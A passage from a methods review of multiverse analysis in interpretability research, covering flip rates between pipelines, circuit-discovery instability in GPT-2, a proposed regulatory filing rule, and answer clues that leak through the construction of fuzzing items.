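| Fuzzing | 4 | 8 | 0.48 |
| All four | 31 | 17 | 0.47 |

A is ahead on detection whatever the text, examples or explainer. The overall modal share and flip rate would still have been 0.65 and 0.47 if A had instead been ahead in 8, 8, 8 and 7 specifications on the four scores, even though no score would then have given a stable answer.

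They also ignore the size of the differences. The results at places 17 and 18 count as opposite conclusions although they are only 0.02 standard deviations apart. An analyst can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a difference must be to matter and classifying anything smaller as no clear difference.

The agreement on detection may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the analyst noticed it only after looking at four scores, and the 12 specifications share features and many passages. If the dictionaries were equal, 12 independent specifications would all agree about once in 2,000 times, but specifications that always moved together would agree every time. Shuffling can show which case is closer to the truth. In each shuffle, the analyst finds the median difference for each score and records the largest of the four, ignoring its sign, to allow for having picked the most impressive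 score. The real median for detection is strong evidence only if it is larger than nearly all of these recorded values.

### The argument against relying on a conclusion that flips

The case for distrusting the broad claim, that A scores above B, has four premises and two conclusions.

1. The claim is about the dictionaries, so it is true or false whichever pipeline an analyst runs.
2. Every specification in the set tests that claim, and nobody has a good reason to trust one more than another.
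3. Some specifications support the claim and others contradict it.
4. The disagreement is too large to be chance.
5. Some specifications therefore give the wrong answer, and nobody can tell which.
6. An analyst who ran only one specification could as reasonably have run another and concluded the opposite, so nobody should rely on the claim until someone explains the disagreement or narrows the claim.

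Sampling noise alone can make two specifications disagree about which dictionary is better. If the true difference between the dictionaries is equal to its standard error, about 16 per cent of estimates will have the wrong sign, and two independent runs of the same specification will disagree about 27 per cent of the time. A flip rate of 27 per cent between specifications would then show only that the difference is small for the size of the study, not that the analyst's choices matter. The analyst should therefore repeat one specification with new features and passages, and compare the flip rate between those runs with the flip rate between specifications.

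Most objections concern the second premise. One is that the options may measure different things. For example, A could be better on detection and B on fuzzing, with no contradiction. Saraceno and Calcagnì require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones, because otherwise the spread in results may come from differences in what is being estimated.

This is a good reason to split the invented claim into four, but it does not justify the original. If a paper says only that A is more interpretable, readers will take that as a general claim, and the disagreement between scores is evidence against it. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that the precise quantity a researcher estimates can itself be a degree of freedom. Including different quantities is reasonable when the aim is to show what researchers might have reported,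 but not when it is to answer one question.

Including unjustified options can also hide a true effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, calculate that if an analyst includes five decisions with two options each, and only one option is justified for each decision, just 3 per cent of the specifications are sound. They simulated a study in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. Combining every measure of inflammation, set of control variables and rule for outliers gave 1,216 specifications with a median effect of 0.01. Only 27 per cent were significant, some of them in the wrong direction, so a reader would probably have concluded that inflammation had no effect.

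The invented comparison is just as sensitive to what the analyst includes. Leaving out fuzzing, perhaps because its scores were all close to chance, would raise the modal share from 0.65 to 0.75. Leaving out purity as well would raise it to 0.88. Both exclusions might be justified, but an analyst could also make them because they wanted A to win.

Finally, counting each specification once is also a choice, because it gives them all equal weight. By weighting the four scores differently, an analyst could get any share of support for A from 33 per cent (all the weight on fuzzing) to 100 per cent (all on detection). Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, describes an earlier dispute about this in sociology. Slez objected that equal weights treat weak and strong models as equally credible, and proposed weighting models by how well they fit the data. Young replied that this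 amounts to choosing a single model, since one model received 94 per cent of the weight in Slez's own example. Interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of fit to use as a weight.

The weights matter less if analysts don't treat the percentage as the final answer. Rohrer and colleagues discuss a stricter reading, under which any result from a justified specification is a possible answer, however few specifications produce it. This avoids weights, but a single odd specification can then make almost any finding uncertain. Finding out why that specification differs is more useful than counting it as one result among many or letting it override the rest.

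### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain options

Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting decisions into three types before building a multiverse. In a Type E decision, the options are equivalent for practical purposes, so they belong in the same multiverse. In a Type N decision, there is good reason to think the options are not equivalent, because they differ in how well they measure something, which effect they estimate, or how precise they are. The analyst should then use the better option, or analyse different effects separately. In a Type U decision, it is uncertain whether the options are equivalent, so the analyst should explore them in separate multiverses that are openly labelled as exploratory.

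Applying this to their simulation reduced the 1,216 specifications to two sets of six. The researchers could not tell whether fatigue was a consequence of depression or one of its causes, so one set adjusted for fatigue and the other did not. Some published multiverses have much worse measurement problems. One included more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from one of the questionnaires had a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the full questionnaire.

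The next table classifies pipeline choices for testing the narrow claim that, on general web text, explanations of A's features pick out whole passages better than explanations of B's features do. The classifications are based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Choice | Options | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | random, or from across the range | E | the two rules gave the same median detection score |
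| Examples | strongest only | N | explanations often miss weak activations |
| Explainer | several capable models | E | average detection scores were nearly equal |
| Explainer | a very small model | N | explanations were clearly worse |
| Activation values in the prompt | shown or left out | E | scores changed by only 0.01 |
| Length of the scoring test | 20 or 200 passages | N | the longer test is more precise |
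| Score | fuzzing instead of detection | N | it tests tokens rather than passages |
| Inactive passages | random text or near misses | N | random text rarely exposes broad explanations |
| Inactive passages | how near the near misses are | U | no agreed standard exists |
| Text | the Pile or C4 | U | scores disagreed for unclear reasons |
| Text | computer code | N | it changes the question |
| Scorer | two capable models | U | they may misjudge different kinds of feature |

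The Type E entries are provisional, because two explainers can have the same average score even though one does better on A's features and the other on B's. If supposedly equivalent options keep giving different winners across the multiverse, the analyst should reclassify the decision.

The earlier count of 864 specifications came from six choices. For this claim, one score, two text collections, two rules for examples, three explainers, three prompts and two scorers remain. If the prompts are equivalent, these options form four multiverses of 18 specifications each, one for each combination of text collection and scorer. An analyst can inspect 18 results individually, which is hardly possible with 864.

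Rohrer and colleagues doubt that the scheme will settle many arguments. They expect uncertain decisions to be common, and each one with two options doubles the number of separate multiverses. Researchers with different knowledge will also sort the options differently, or may call options equivalent when that suits their result. Two research groups ran specification curve analyses of the same datasets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any association was small, while the other, which looked specifically at girls and social media, found a substantial negative association.

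### When a control variable changes the question

The sharpest dispute in 2026 is about control variables, which researchers hold constant to make a fair comparison. Whether to include one depends on what causes what. Okubo's main example is the effect of trade union membership on wages. If people in some occupations are more likely to join a union and also earn more, researchers should compare members with non-members in the same occupation. But if joining a union helps people get into better-paid occupations, adjusting for occupation removes part of the effect they want to measure.

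Okubo proposes drawing a diagram of each plausible causal account, working out which sets of control variables it allows, and running a separate multiverse for each account. When Okubo combined all the specifications, the evidence for higher union wages looked fragile. One estimate in five was negative, and the average estimate was only 1.05 times the total uncertainty from sampling and choice of model, below the usual threshold of 2. Yet the effect was positive and significant under each of the six accounts that allowed an estimate. A seventh account allowed no estimate from the available data, so the conclusion depends on rejecting that account. For the hurricanes, the effect was weak and rarely significant under every account.

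The same problem can arise when comparing two dictionaries, A and B. Suppose that in both, rarely active features score 0.8 on average and frequently active ones score 0.6. Three quarters of A's sampled features are rarely active, compared with one quarter of B's. A then averages 0.75 and B averages 0.65, but the gap disappears if the analyst compares features that are active equally often.

Both comparisons look reasonable, and the right one depends on why A has more rare features. If A's training method produces them, they are part of its effect, and matching features by frequency would hide a real advantage. If the analyst searched more text for A, so that more of its rare features reached the minimum number of examples, the gap comes from the sampling, and matching would remove that gap. The average of the two results, a gap of 0.05, would not be the right estimate in either case.

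Researchers disagree about how strictly to exclude doubtful specifications. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion estimates on four topics in political science and found that even the direction of many well-studied effects was uncertain. Auspurg replied that most of the specifications were unjustified, and kept only 1,152 of 92,160 for one application. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that researchers disagree about what is justified, so excluding too much can assume away the uncertainty the analysis is meant to explore. Okubo's approach seems the best response to both sides, because readers can see which causal assumption each result needs. Okubo notes that *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide for several disciplines, also recommends separate multiverses for different target quantities.

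### Rules for admitting a specification

Simonsohn and colleagues admit a specification if it is consistent with the theory, statistically valid and not redundant. For an interpretability pipeline, these conditions and the objections above suggest five rules:

- It tests the claim as stated.
- Its score can recognise a good explanation. It should give correct explanations of known features higher scores than random explanations or deliberately broad ones.
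- It adds something new. Two versions of a prompt that differ only in punctuation count as one option.
- Its parts fit together. An explainer that reads activations directly uses no text examples, so it should appear once instead of once for every rule for selecting examples.
- The analyst admits it before seeing which dictionary it favours.

The last rule still allows some checks on real data. Del Giudice and Gangestad accept checks of a measure's validity, even after data collection, as long as the checks do not use the outcome of interest. An analyst could mix the features from both dictionaries, hide the labels, and drop any score that rates random explanations as highly as real ones. The analyst could fairly drop fuzzing for that reason, but not because B came out ahead.

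One analyst will probably overlook some options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) recommends collecting them from many researchers, which also makes it harder for one person to add or omit options selectively. For an interpretability pipeline, the group should include people who use different libraries.

### Reading estimates or specifications

Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish two ways to read a finished multiverse. Analysts can take an estimate-centric approach and look at the results as a group, for instance by counting how many are significant, or take a specification-centric approach and always connect a result to the choices that produced it. The paper cites a review by Modrák that found the estimate-centric approach in about a quarter of multiverse analyses. Most methodologists prefer the specification-centric approach, and critics of the estimate-centric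 one say that a mass of poorly justified results can cast doubt on sound findings.

In the invented comparison, an estimate-centric summary would be that 65 per cent of specifications favour A. A specification-centric summary would be that A is consistently ahead on detection, usually ahead on simulation and behind on most fuzzing tests. The second is more useful to someone choosing a dictionary, because they can see whether A is ahead on the kind of test that matters for their purpose.

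The usual plots make this reading difficult. A density plot shows how often each size of result occurs but not the choices behind it. It also encourages readers to treat the most common result as the most likely to be true, which Hall and colleagues call an "illusion of probability". A specification curve includes the choices, but Linde and colleagues find it hard to match results to choices even with 144 specifications, and almost impossible with 1,728. They propose a decision tree that keeps only the most important decisions. For the invented comparison, the first branch would probably separate detection from the other scores, and its end point would contain 12 results favouring A and none favouring B.

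### Preregistration and a standard pipeline

Steegen et al. point out that a preregistered choice can still be arbitrary. Suppose two teams each preregister a different one of the 48 specifications, picked at random. Even if both follow their plans exactly, they reach opposite conclusions 47 per cent of the time, which is the flip rate.

Preregistration works better alongside a multiverse analysis than in place of one. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole specification curve. When running every combination is impractical, Linde and colleagues, in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend running a small selection of important ones and preregistering that selection, because choosing it is another degree of freedom. For the comparison of dictionaries, the plan should include the claim, the options included, the smallest difference that matters and the rule for handling failures.

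The field could also agree on one standard pipeline. This would take little effort, and scores from different papers would be much easier to compare if everyone used the same text, explainer, prompt, scorer and test passages. It would largely remove Van der Ben and colleagues' main worry, that differences between papers come from their pipelines.

But agreement under a standard pipeline would partly reflect convention. If the standard were detection with random inactive passages, every paper's results would favour dictionaries whose explanations are too broad, and replication would not reveal the mistake. Developers would also start designing dictionaries to do well on the standard test. The risk is real, since SAEBench, an existing standard, contains the two measures that failed Chanin's checks. A standard that depends on a commercial model would also have to change whenever the company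 withdrew that model.

A reasonable compromise is to report the standard pipeline in every paper and run a preregistered multiverse for the claims that matter most. With 240 features from each dictionary, one pipeline needs 960 calls if each explanation and each score takes one call. All 48 specifications together need 28,800 calls, because each feature has 12 explanations and 48 scores. At the thousand calls an hour that van der Ben and colleagues made, the full comparison would take a little over a day. Other interpretability methods can need far more computation per run, but researchers have already completed a multiverse for automated circuit discovery, which searches for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour.

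## A completed multiverse in automated circuit discovery

Many interpretability researchers study circuits instead of single features. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of a network's computational graph that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. In a language model, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one is part of the input to the other. Researchers can then describe a circuit as a list of edges.

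The standard test case is indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls this the most replicated task in circuit discovery. In 2023, Wang and colleagues manually mapped a circuit for the task in GPT-2 small. Some attention heads in the circuit detect that "John" appears twice, others steer the model away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output.

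Automated circuit discovery replaces the manual search with software. It runs the model on the sentence and on a corrupted version with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". It then replaces the value passing along one edge with the value from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, the edge matters. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing them individually is slow, and faster methods estimate each effect from a gradient:

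$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(\mathbf{x})}\cdot\left(f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})-f(\mathbf{x})\right).$$

Here $M$ is a measure of the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", and $f(\mathbf{x})$ and $f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$ are a component's activations on the original and corrupted text. The analyst keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

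### What researchers already knew about unstable circuits

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model. Researchers test this by ablating everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with values that carry no information about the example. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in this procedure. For instance, a researcher can ablate nodes or edges, and the new values can be zeros, averages over many prompts or values from a corrupted prompt. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

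For the indirect-object task, the faithfulness score is the gap between the circuit's scores for the two names, as a percentage of the full model's gap. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent for their circuit. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways and got scores above 100 per cent and below zero. Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. If the model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging the gaps first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent, while averaging the two percentages gives (75 + 200)/2 = 137.5 per cent.

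Some of these choices change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so how the models worked was not in doubt. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Ablating the edge by setting its value to zero destroys that information, so by that test the edge belongs in the circuit, but swapping in its value from another prompt changes nothing, so by that test it does not. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly when the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

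Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They resampled the prompts 100 times and compared the resulting circuits' edges, using the same overlap measure as for top-ten lists of features. On the indirect-object task, the average overlap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small and 0.39 for the larger Llama 3.2 1B. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap is above 0.8.

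They also varied several settings at once for another task, in which GPT-2 small has to name a year later than a given one. The most common edge appeared in 92 per cent of 330 circuits, but fewer than 50 edges appeared in at least half of them.

More data could fix some but not all of this instability. Méloux and colleagues distinguish the instability from non-identifiability, where no amount of data would single out one correct circuit. An earlier study from the same group found non-identifiability in networks small enough to check every candidate. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

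### A grid of seven choices

None of these studies counted how often a different pipeline would lead an analyst to a different conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, made that count for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by crossing seven analysis choices in a preregistered multiverse. Every option came from a published implementation, and the study used the library that Miller and colleagues had released.

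| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective, the quantity that guides the search | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 |
| Metric for evaluating a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the seven ablation methods never use a corrupted prompt, so the second and third choices give $5\times4+2=22$ combinations instead of 28. That makes $7\times22\times2\times5=1{,}540$ discovery runs. Evaluating each with four metrics and three thresholds gives 18,480 specifications. Before the main run, Mahale registered the analysis and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

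An error in the library made one discovery objective crash every time, leaving 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these (52 per cent), no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit with between 10 and 10,000 edges.

### From a circuit to a claim

Two circuits with different edges may still support the same conclusion, so Mahale needed a rule for turning a circuit into a claim. This rule, the claim map, is ordinary code that always gives the same claim for the same circuit. A language model would have mixed variation between circuits with variation in its own descriptions of them.

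The main version of the map records which group of layers dominates the circuit (early, middle or late) and how many components the circuit involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). For example, the resulting claim might be that the behaviour depends mainly on a few components in late layers. A coarser version records only the layer group, and a finer one adds the part of the input that matters most. Mahale built a separate map for people affected by a system's decisions, and this map puts the input first.

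These are the counts for the main version:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 477 | 36 | 3,107 |
| Middle | 269 | 283 | 90 |
| Late | 2,153 | 657 | 489 |

The modal share is $3{,}107/7{,}561=0.411$. With more than two possible claims, the flip rate is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of specifications that give claim $c$ and $N$ is the total number of specifications. The fraction is the chance that two different specifications give the same claim, here 0.268, so the flip rate is 73.2 per cent. An even split among nine claims would give about 88.9 per cent.

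The most common claim places the task in early layers, and the second most common, produced by 28.5 per cent of specifications, places it in late layers. Two competent analysts could therefore give contradictory accounts of where the model does the task. Coarser claims were more stable, but still too unstable to rely on. The flip rate was 57.3 per cent for the layer claim alone and 39.5 per cent for the coarsest claim addressed to an affected person, which had only two possible values.

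The claim map is also an analyst's choice, and Mahale tested part of it. When Mahale changed the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed, the flip rate stayed between 70 and 77 per cent. Naming the dominant layers may still exaggerate the conflict, because in the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped, the heads that detect a repeated name are mostly in early layers and the name movers are in late ones. Reporting both sets of layers would have reduced the contradictions.

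### Fixing one choice at a time

For each choice, Mahale calculated the flip rate that would remain if everyone used the same option. This estimates how much a standards body could reduce the problem by standardizing the most influential choice.

| Choice fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
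| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Holding the metric constant reduces disagreement the most, but more than half of the pairs still disagree. The metric accounts for only 0.7 per cent of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounts for 78.8 per cent. A standards body that considered only circuit size would therefore standardise the ablation method and leave most of the disagreement between claims in place.

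The last row does not show that the seed is harmless. Even if every new seed changed the claim at random, giving all analysts the same seed would still leave their claims scattered, because their other choices differ. Measuring the noise from the seed requires the flip rate between specifications that differ only in their seed.

The table also shows the effect of fixing only one choice, whereas an analyst with a precise question would fix several. As the compiled transformers showed, different ablations can test different properties of a circuit, so Del Giudice and Gangestad's scheme would put many of them in separate multiverses. The flip rate within one of those multiverses could be much lower than 70 per cent.

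### How circuit size affects the result

Mahale warns that circuit size distorts several of the pooled figures. The threshold rule sets the size, so it is not one of the seven choices. Comparing only circuits of equal size reduces the flip rate from 73.2 to 27.5 per cent, far more than fixing any of the choices does. For the layer claim alone, the rate at equal size is 27.1 per cent, still above the 20 per cent cutoff Mahale set in advance for calling a claim unstable.

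To judge these figures, Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes. The next table gives flip rates for the main claim.

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
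| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges all led to the same claim, which, judging by the counts, must be "early layers, distributed". These circuits therefore account for 87 per cent of the support for the most common claim. A circuit with 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the model's edges and explains very little. Without the two largest sizes, 68 per cent of the remaining specifications point to late layers, 19 per cent to early layers and 13 per cent to middle layers. Much of the disagreement between early and late layers thus comes from differences in circuit size.

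However, the 27.1 per cent figure understates how often the layer claim flips among smaller circuits. The two largest sizes contribute about 40 per cent of the same-size pairs, and none of those pairs disagree. Among same-size pairs of circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, the claim flips in about 45 per cent.

The comparison with random circuits depends on circuit size. For the layer claim with size held fixed, random circuits have a flip rate of 38.2 per cent, higher than that of discovered circuits, so the discovered circuits do contain some information. But most of this advantage comes from circuits with ten edges, which make up more than half of the same-size pairs. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits are more stable than discovered ones, because a random selection that large involves most or all of the model's components. Random circuits with 500 edges usually lead to the same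 claim, and those with 1,000 or more always do. When Mahale pooled all sizes, random circuits had the lower flip rate (67.7 per cent, compared with 73.2 per cent for discovered circuits), which Mahale treats as an artefact of size.

Differences in size also make the circuits seem less alike than they are. The median pair has an overlap of 4 per cent, but a circuit with 20 edges that lies entirely inside one with 5,000 has an overlap of 20/5,000, or 0.4 per cent. In about 28 per cent of pairs, one circuit has at most 20 edges and the other at least 5,000, so their overlap could not exceed 0.4 per cent even if the larger circuit contained the smaller.

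Discarding specifications also unbalanced the results. Mahale's four metrics were comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit harms the model), sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone), the difference between the scores for the two names, and KL divergence, which compares the circuit's whole output with the model's. Nearly every specification that used comprehensiveness produced a circuit, compared with 22 per cent of those that used sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52 per cent of the results instead of a quarter. If "no acceptable circuit" had counted as a result, it would have been the most common one, at 52 per cent of all specifications.

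The 73.2 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the rules for accepting circuits. The more modest finding, that circuits of equal size often point to different layers, is better supported, but only for one model and one task. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model from another family, with 924 discovery runs and three seeds instead of five, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

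Nor can the result be carried over to explanations in words, for which van der Ben and colleagues' study gives no comparable flip rate.

### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Different circuits might carry out the same computation. If so, Mahale's flip rate partly reflects which of several equivalent circuits the software happened to pick.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, it varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture. The average overlap between circuits from different bands ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 across models, and rarer tokens gave larger circuits in all but the smallest model. On that evidence alone, the models seemed to process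 rare and common tokens differently.

Testing the circuits on each other's data suggested otherwise. The researchers started with the edges that all the circuits shared, then added edges found for only one band. This improved performance on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy missing when only the fully shared edges were used. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the copying intact.

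Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a real difference, since a method that couldn't would have given the same result. They used small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. Separate ablations had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In all six, the circuits for the two rules differed, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

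Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse are not interchangeable, because they succeed and fail on different examples. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two circuits that are each right on 90 per cent of examples would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82$ per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. That level of agreement would give a kappa of 0, and complete agreement would give 1. Mahale's circuits agree on 60.3 per cent of examples, with a kappa of 0.015. Kappa stays below 0.05 at every circuit size.

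This is weaker evidence than it seems. The smallest circuits, with ten edges, make up a third of the results and are right only 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing between the two names. If two circuits barely do the task, we can learn little from their disagreements about how the model does it. The largest circuits are right about 95 per cent of the time, so their kappa depends on a small number of mistakes. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples in all but the smallest model. Those circuits were also right far more often, so much of the agreement would be expected by chance.

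The circuits in the two studies also differ in how well they perform. In all but the smallest Pythia model, every circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy, while Mahale's multiverse includes many that do far worse. A fairer test would keep only the circuits that do the indirect-object task well, then repeat the transfer tests and activation swaps on them. Without that test, it is unclear whether Mahale's circuits represent different computations or different selections from the same computation.

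The answer matters less for a claim about layers. If different layers can dominate equivalent circuits, reporting only one circuit still misleads readers about where the computation happens. Bayat Makou and colleagues also advise against treating a single circuit as the unique mechanism. They recommend extracting at least three circuits and keeping the edges found in most of them.

### A proposed rule for regulatory filings

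Mahale's concern is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation covering, as Mahale quotes it, "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. A provider might use a circuit to meet these requirements, but another analyst with the same system and software might have filed an incompatible one.

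Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a claim only if its modal share $\pi^*$ is high enough:

$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of specifications that may disagree. The provider would first list the defensible options, with a published source for each, and publish the code that turns circuits into claims. It would then run the multiverse and report the modal share, the flip rate, the share of discarded specifications for each option, and a breakdown of any pooled figure. Mahale considered tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. No version of the indirect-object claim met even the loosest. The closest was the coarsest claim for affected people, with a modal share of 72.9 per cent.

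This is Mahale's proposal and not part of the Act. Its main advantage is that a regulator would not have to decide which ablation or metric is correct. It would also discourage providers from making broad claims on narrow evidence. In the invented comparison of two dictionaries, for example, "A scores higher than B" would fail with a modal share of 65 per cent, while "A scores higher than B on detection" would pass with 100 per cent.

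But a regulator would still have to judge the options to some extent. A provider could raise the modal share by listing several near-duplicates of a favourable option or by leaving out an unfavourable one. Requiring a published source for each option would not prevent this, because the literature contains plenty of near-duplicates and unfavourable options. The rule also needs a minimum standard for the circuits. Otherwise, circuits that barely do the task could make a sound claim fail. Very large circuits could also let an empty claim pass. In Mahale's data, random circuits with 1,000 edges or more always give the same claim, so they would pass at any tolerance.

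## When every pipeline agrees and the result still says little

Mahale's largest circuits with randomly chosen edges all led to the same claim. A stable result can therefore be uninformative or wrong. Agreement across a multiverse does not establish validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

Suppose an analyst compares dictionaries A and B under many specifications. The difference found by specification $j$ is

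$$d_j=\Delta+b+e_j,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference, $b$ is a bias that all the specifications share, and $e_j$ is whatever is peculiar to specification $j$. Only $e_j$ varies, so $b$ adds nothing to the spread of results. If $\Delta$ is 0, $b$ is 0.05 and the $e_j$ have a standard deviation of 0.01, A will win under practically every specification. The flip rate will be 0 although the dictionaries are equally good. Shuffling the dictionary labels over features would not expose the mistake either, because the scores really do differ by more than chance would produce.

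To find a bias that all the pipelines share, researchers need a test for which they know what result a valid score would give. For example, a high score for explanation quality should be hard to get without an explanation, and a score for what a network has learned should be lower for an untrained network than for a trained one.

### Items that give away the answer

To build the items that a scorer judges, software cuts the passages and, for fuzzing, marks some of the tokens. Chen tested how well someone could score from these construction details alone, using explanation-free rules, which ignore both the explanation and the text.

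The main test used Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of a GPT-2 small dictionary. In an activating item, the software marks only the tokens whose value is at least 30 per cent of the highest value in the passage. In a non-activating item, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating item, rounded up. Weakly active tokens count towards this average but are not marked in activating items, so non-activating items usually have more marks.

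For feature 4,127, its values on "tide came back" might be 9, 2 and 1. Only "tide" reaches the threshold of 2.7, so the item has one mark. If activating items have 2.6 active tokens on average, every non-activating item gets three marks. Anyone who knew this could answer "no" to items with three marks and "yes" to the rest. In the real runs, non-activating items averaged 3.6 marks and activating items averaged 1.9.

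Counting fails only on activating items that happen to carry the same number of marks as the non-activating ones. If their share is $q$, the balanced accuracy is

$$\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac12\big[(1-q)+1\big]=1-\frac q2 .$$

In the GPT-2 runs, $q$ was about 6 per cent, so counting reached 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models given the explanation. Chen found similar clues in other pipelines.

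| Items | Clue | Score from the clue alone | Language-model scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi fuzzing | non-activating items always have the 25th token marked | 0.978 | not tested |
| Neuronpedia passages, used for simulation | strongest activation usually on the centre token | 0.732 | no stored scores |
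| OpenAI simulation | strongest passages listed first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first three rows give balanced accuracy and the last two give correlations. The centre-token clue exists because Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which is on the ninth token in 91 per cent of activating passages. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gives a correlation of 0.732. GPT-4 could not have used the OpenAI clue, because its input did not include the order of the passages. Detection items have no marks to count.

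The counting rule has one unfair advantage because Chen supplies the number of marks on the non-activating items. But a rule that uses only the item itself, and returns "yes" when the marked tokens form one unbroken stretch, scored 0.913 in a preregistered test on 500 further GPT-2 features, where the language models averaged 0.844. On Gemma it scored only 0.730, lower than the language models.

An analyst could vary the text, explainer, prompt and scorer, but if the same code built the items, every fuzzing specification could still contain the counting clue. Chen makes this point about van der Ben and colleagues' study, which measured how unstable fuzzing scores are but could not have detected a clue present in every setting.

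A clue like this could also favour one dictionary over another. Counting marks scored 0.028 lower on the larger of two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, which had about 131,000 and 16,000 features. Paulo and colleagues had reported a fuzzing score 0.03 higher for the larger one. A scorer that counted marks would therefore be biased against the larger dictionary by about as much as the difference researchers were trying to measure.

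### Whether scorers use the clues

Chen then removed the clues by giving each non-activating item the marks of an activating item of the same length. The score from counting marks fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only −0.001 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.005 to 0.003), so Llama's score evidently did not come from counting marks. This fits Paulo and colleagues' earlier finding that random explanations have a median fuzzing score of only 0.51, since a scorer that ignored the explanation would have done as well with a random explanation as with the real one.

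Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied on the position of the marks. Activating items nearly always have the centre token marked, and Gemini accepted the exceptions 24 percentage points less often than other activating items from the same run. Llama's acceptance rate dropped by only about 4 points on the same items, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain Gemini's drop. Google has since shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen retested with Gemma 3 27B. Its score rose by 0.028 without the clues, but a quarter of its responses were unusable, so this is weak evidence.

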